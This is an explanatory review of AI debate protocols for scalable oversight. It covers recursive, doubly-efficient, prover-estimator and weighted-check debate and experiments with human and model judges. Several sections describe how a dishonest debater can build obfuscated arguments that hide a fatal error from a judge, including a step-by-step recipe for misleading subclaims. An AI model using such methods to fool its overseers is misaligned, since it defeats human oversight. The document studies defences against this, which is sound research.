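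Some arguments are too long to write out in full. In *recursive debate*, the defender breaks the main claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one, and the defender breaks that one down, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value, and the defender traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

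When the dispute is over a calculation, each round of debate can halve the disputed part. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which the defender states the intermediate result at the midpoint and the opponent says which half contains the error. Six rounds narrow a forty-step calculation to one disputed step, and twenty rounds do the same for a million steps.

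In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. The defender writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and the opponent gives the address of one wrong gate. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For *s* gates, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

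### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose a debater claims the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The opponent knows at least one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the debater keeps splitting the ranges, the opponent never knows which part to dispute. Nearly every small range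 the judge checks will contain no factor, so the argument looks sound.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the opponent could explain to the judge why a failure to find factors proves nothing. They had more trouble in their debates with physics questions about icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. They describe a general method for making a misleading argument, in which the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, many of the subclaims will be false, and the debater can use these false subclaims to defend the answer.

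An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, about 30 claims made up less than half of the tree, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust a large argument only if random checking would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be short, or to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

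### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making the defender write out the whole argument. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. The defender carries out an agreed procedure and writes down every step.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier ones it uses, and decides whether it is right.

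*Doubly-efficient* means that both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. An honest opponent can find any error by carrying out the procedure itself and comparing the steps, so it never has to solve a problem harder than the original. By the theorem, the honest side then always wins, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

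The theorem assumes that a person could in principle have checked the full argument, and that the models can predict how a person would judge each step. It therefore doesn't cover answers whose only complete justification is too long to write. Debate saves only human time, since each debater still has to go through the full argument.

A second version allows for disagreement among human raters. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, the defender leaves out a study and predicts that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

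This version works only if small changes in human judgement have a limited effect on the final answer. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K*ε. The number of judgements needed then grows with *K*², not with the length of the argument. But the protocol as printed uses 192*d*² ln 100 judgements, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, which is about 20 million even for *K* = 1. Nobody could run that with human raters, though the theorem is about how the number grows, and a different proof might need far fewer judgements.

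### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a recursive protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains the proofs, and its July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the original main theorem. The debate goes as follows:

1. The *prover* answers the question, and the *estimator* gives a probability for each possible answer.
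2. The prover breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong. When the debate moves to that subclaim, the prover says whether the probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

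Suppose the estimator first gave a claim the probability *p*, and its probabilities for the subclaims later imply *p*′. Before seeing *p*′, the prover chooses *s* = 1 if it thinks *p* is too low, −1 if it thinks *p* is too high, and 0 if *p* seems about right. It then earns

*s*(*p*′ − *p*),

multiplied by a weight that increases each round, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the human judgement, 1 or 0, takes the place of *p*′. The prover also earns a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator finds its answer likely.

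Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 0.9 chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the main claim must be false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate is off by 0.01. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw, even though nobody has found it.

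Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. If the prover answers every subclaim correctly and uses a stable breakdown, which the next paragraph defines, its expected payoff is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does. Here *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown and *ρ* measures its stability. For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds the average payoff to at most

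P(the prover's answer is right) / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*.

The error *η* can be as small as desired if the estimator has enough computing power. A prover therefore earns the highest average reward over many questions by being right, but the result does not guarantee a correct verdict in any single debate.

A breakdown is *ρ-stable* if small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being reversed, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρ*ε of changing. The forty-step derivation is a bad case. Suppose all forty steps are needed and one of them, chosen at random, is false. Each step has only a 1/40 chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to lose its support, so *ρ* is 40. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol will reject that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues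 see this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

The estimator's work also grows by a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be broken into only a few. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting any error that the prover can exploit, but nobody could carry out this construction because each correction requires knowing the truth.

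Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator instead. They used Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's probabilities did not become steadily more accurate, and the smallest prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. Their experiment can't show this, because all the models were small and the debates were short. They also did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

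### Random checks with calculated weights

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues again uses random checks, but their probabilities depend on the structure of the argument. The defender breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. In every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The opponent finds the weights with the smallest total, which is again *ρ*. It then picks a subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*.

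If the defender's conclusion is false, the subclaims the defender got wrong form one of those sets. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even without knowing which ones are wrong.

Suppose the model labels A, B and C in the engineer's worked example as true. The conclusion changes if A is false, or if B and C are both false. A therefore needs a weight of 1, and B and C need 1 between them, for a total of 2. If the engineer checks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, she has at least a 50% chance of finding any error that makes the answer wrong. Misreported probabilities can't lower that chance, because the weights don't use them.

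| Argument | *ρ* | Chance that one check finds a decisive error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A, and at least one of B and C | 2 | 50% |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and the model says 66 do | 3.9 | 26% |
| The same, but the model says only 50 do | 50 | 2% |
| All forty steps of a derivation are needed | 40 | 2.5% |

If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once, so it has to find an argument that does not depend on a single paper. With *d* levels, one debate finds the error with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With three levels and a *ρ* of 4, about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of finding it. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

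Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements can do much better. For the forty-step derivation, the opponent and the judge would together have to examine at least 32 steps to reach the right verdict 90% of the time. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which moves almost all of the examination to the opponent. The opponent then has to predict what a person would say about each step.

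### An experiment with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, using only language models as judges. In debate, a stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the judge received only the defence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

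The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score (macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong solutions equally). The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
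| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes were not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so nearly all of the benefit came from one independent critique.

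Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to confirm this explanation. Both conditions also failed in the same, less capable pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses weak judges differently, by having models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

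### What changes when a person is the judge

The theorems treat human judgements as correct by definition. Under this assumption, they show that a few reliable judgements can settle a very long argument even when one debater is dishonest. They leave open whether people's judgements are reliable enough. Zhang and colleagues contrast these theorems with their own protocol, which allows for the person's mistakes.

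Human mistakes can do more harm when an opponent chooses which step gets checked. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects 2% of true steps in general but 30% of those about load formulas, and a correct forty-step derivation contains two load formulas. If she checked one step at random, she would reject the derivation 3.4% of the time. A dishonest opponent can exploit this weakness by pointing to a load formula every time, and would then win 30% of the debates.

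The version of doubly-efficient debate with human raters lets the raters disagree but assumes they don't share mistakes. If three quarters of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the defender wins by predicting that fraction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Barnes and Christiano are more pessimistic about obfuscation, because they believe many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough for debate to verify.

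*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known technologies, read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

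Carro and colleagues see the results as support for debate with human judges. People did improve, but they ended up not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The participants read whole debates of up to 600 words, so the experiment does not show how well people judge a single step that an opponent has picked.
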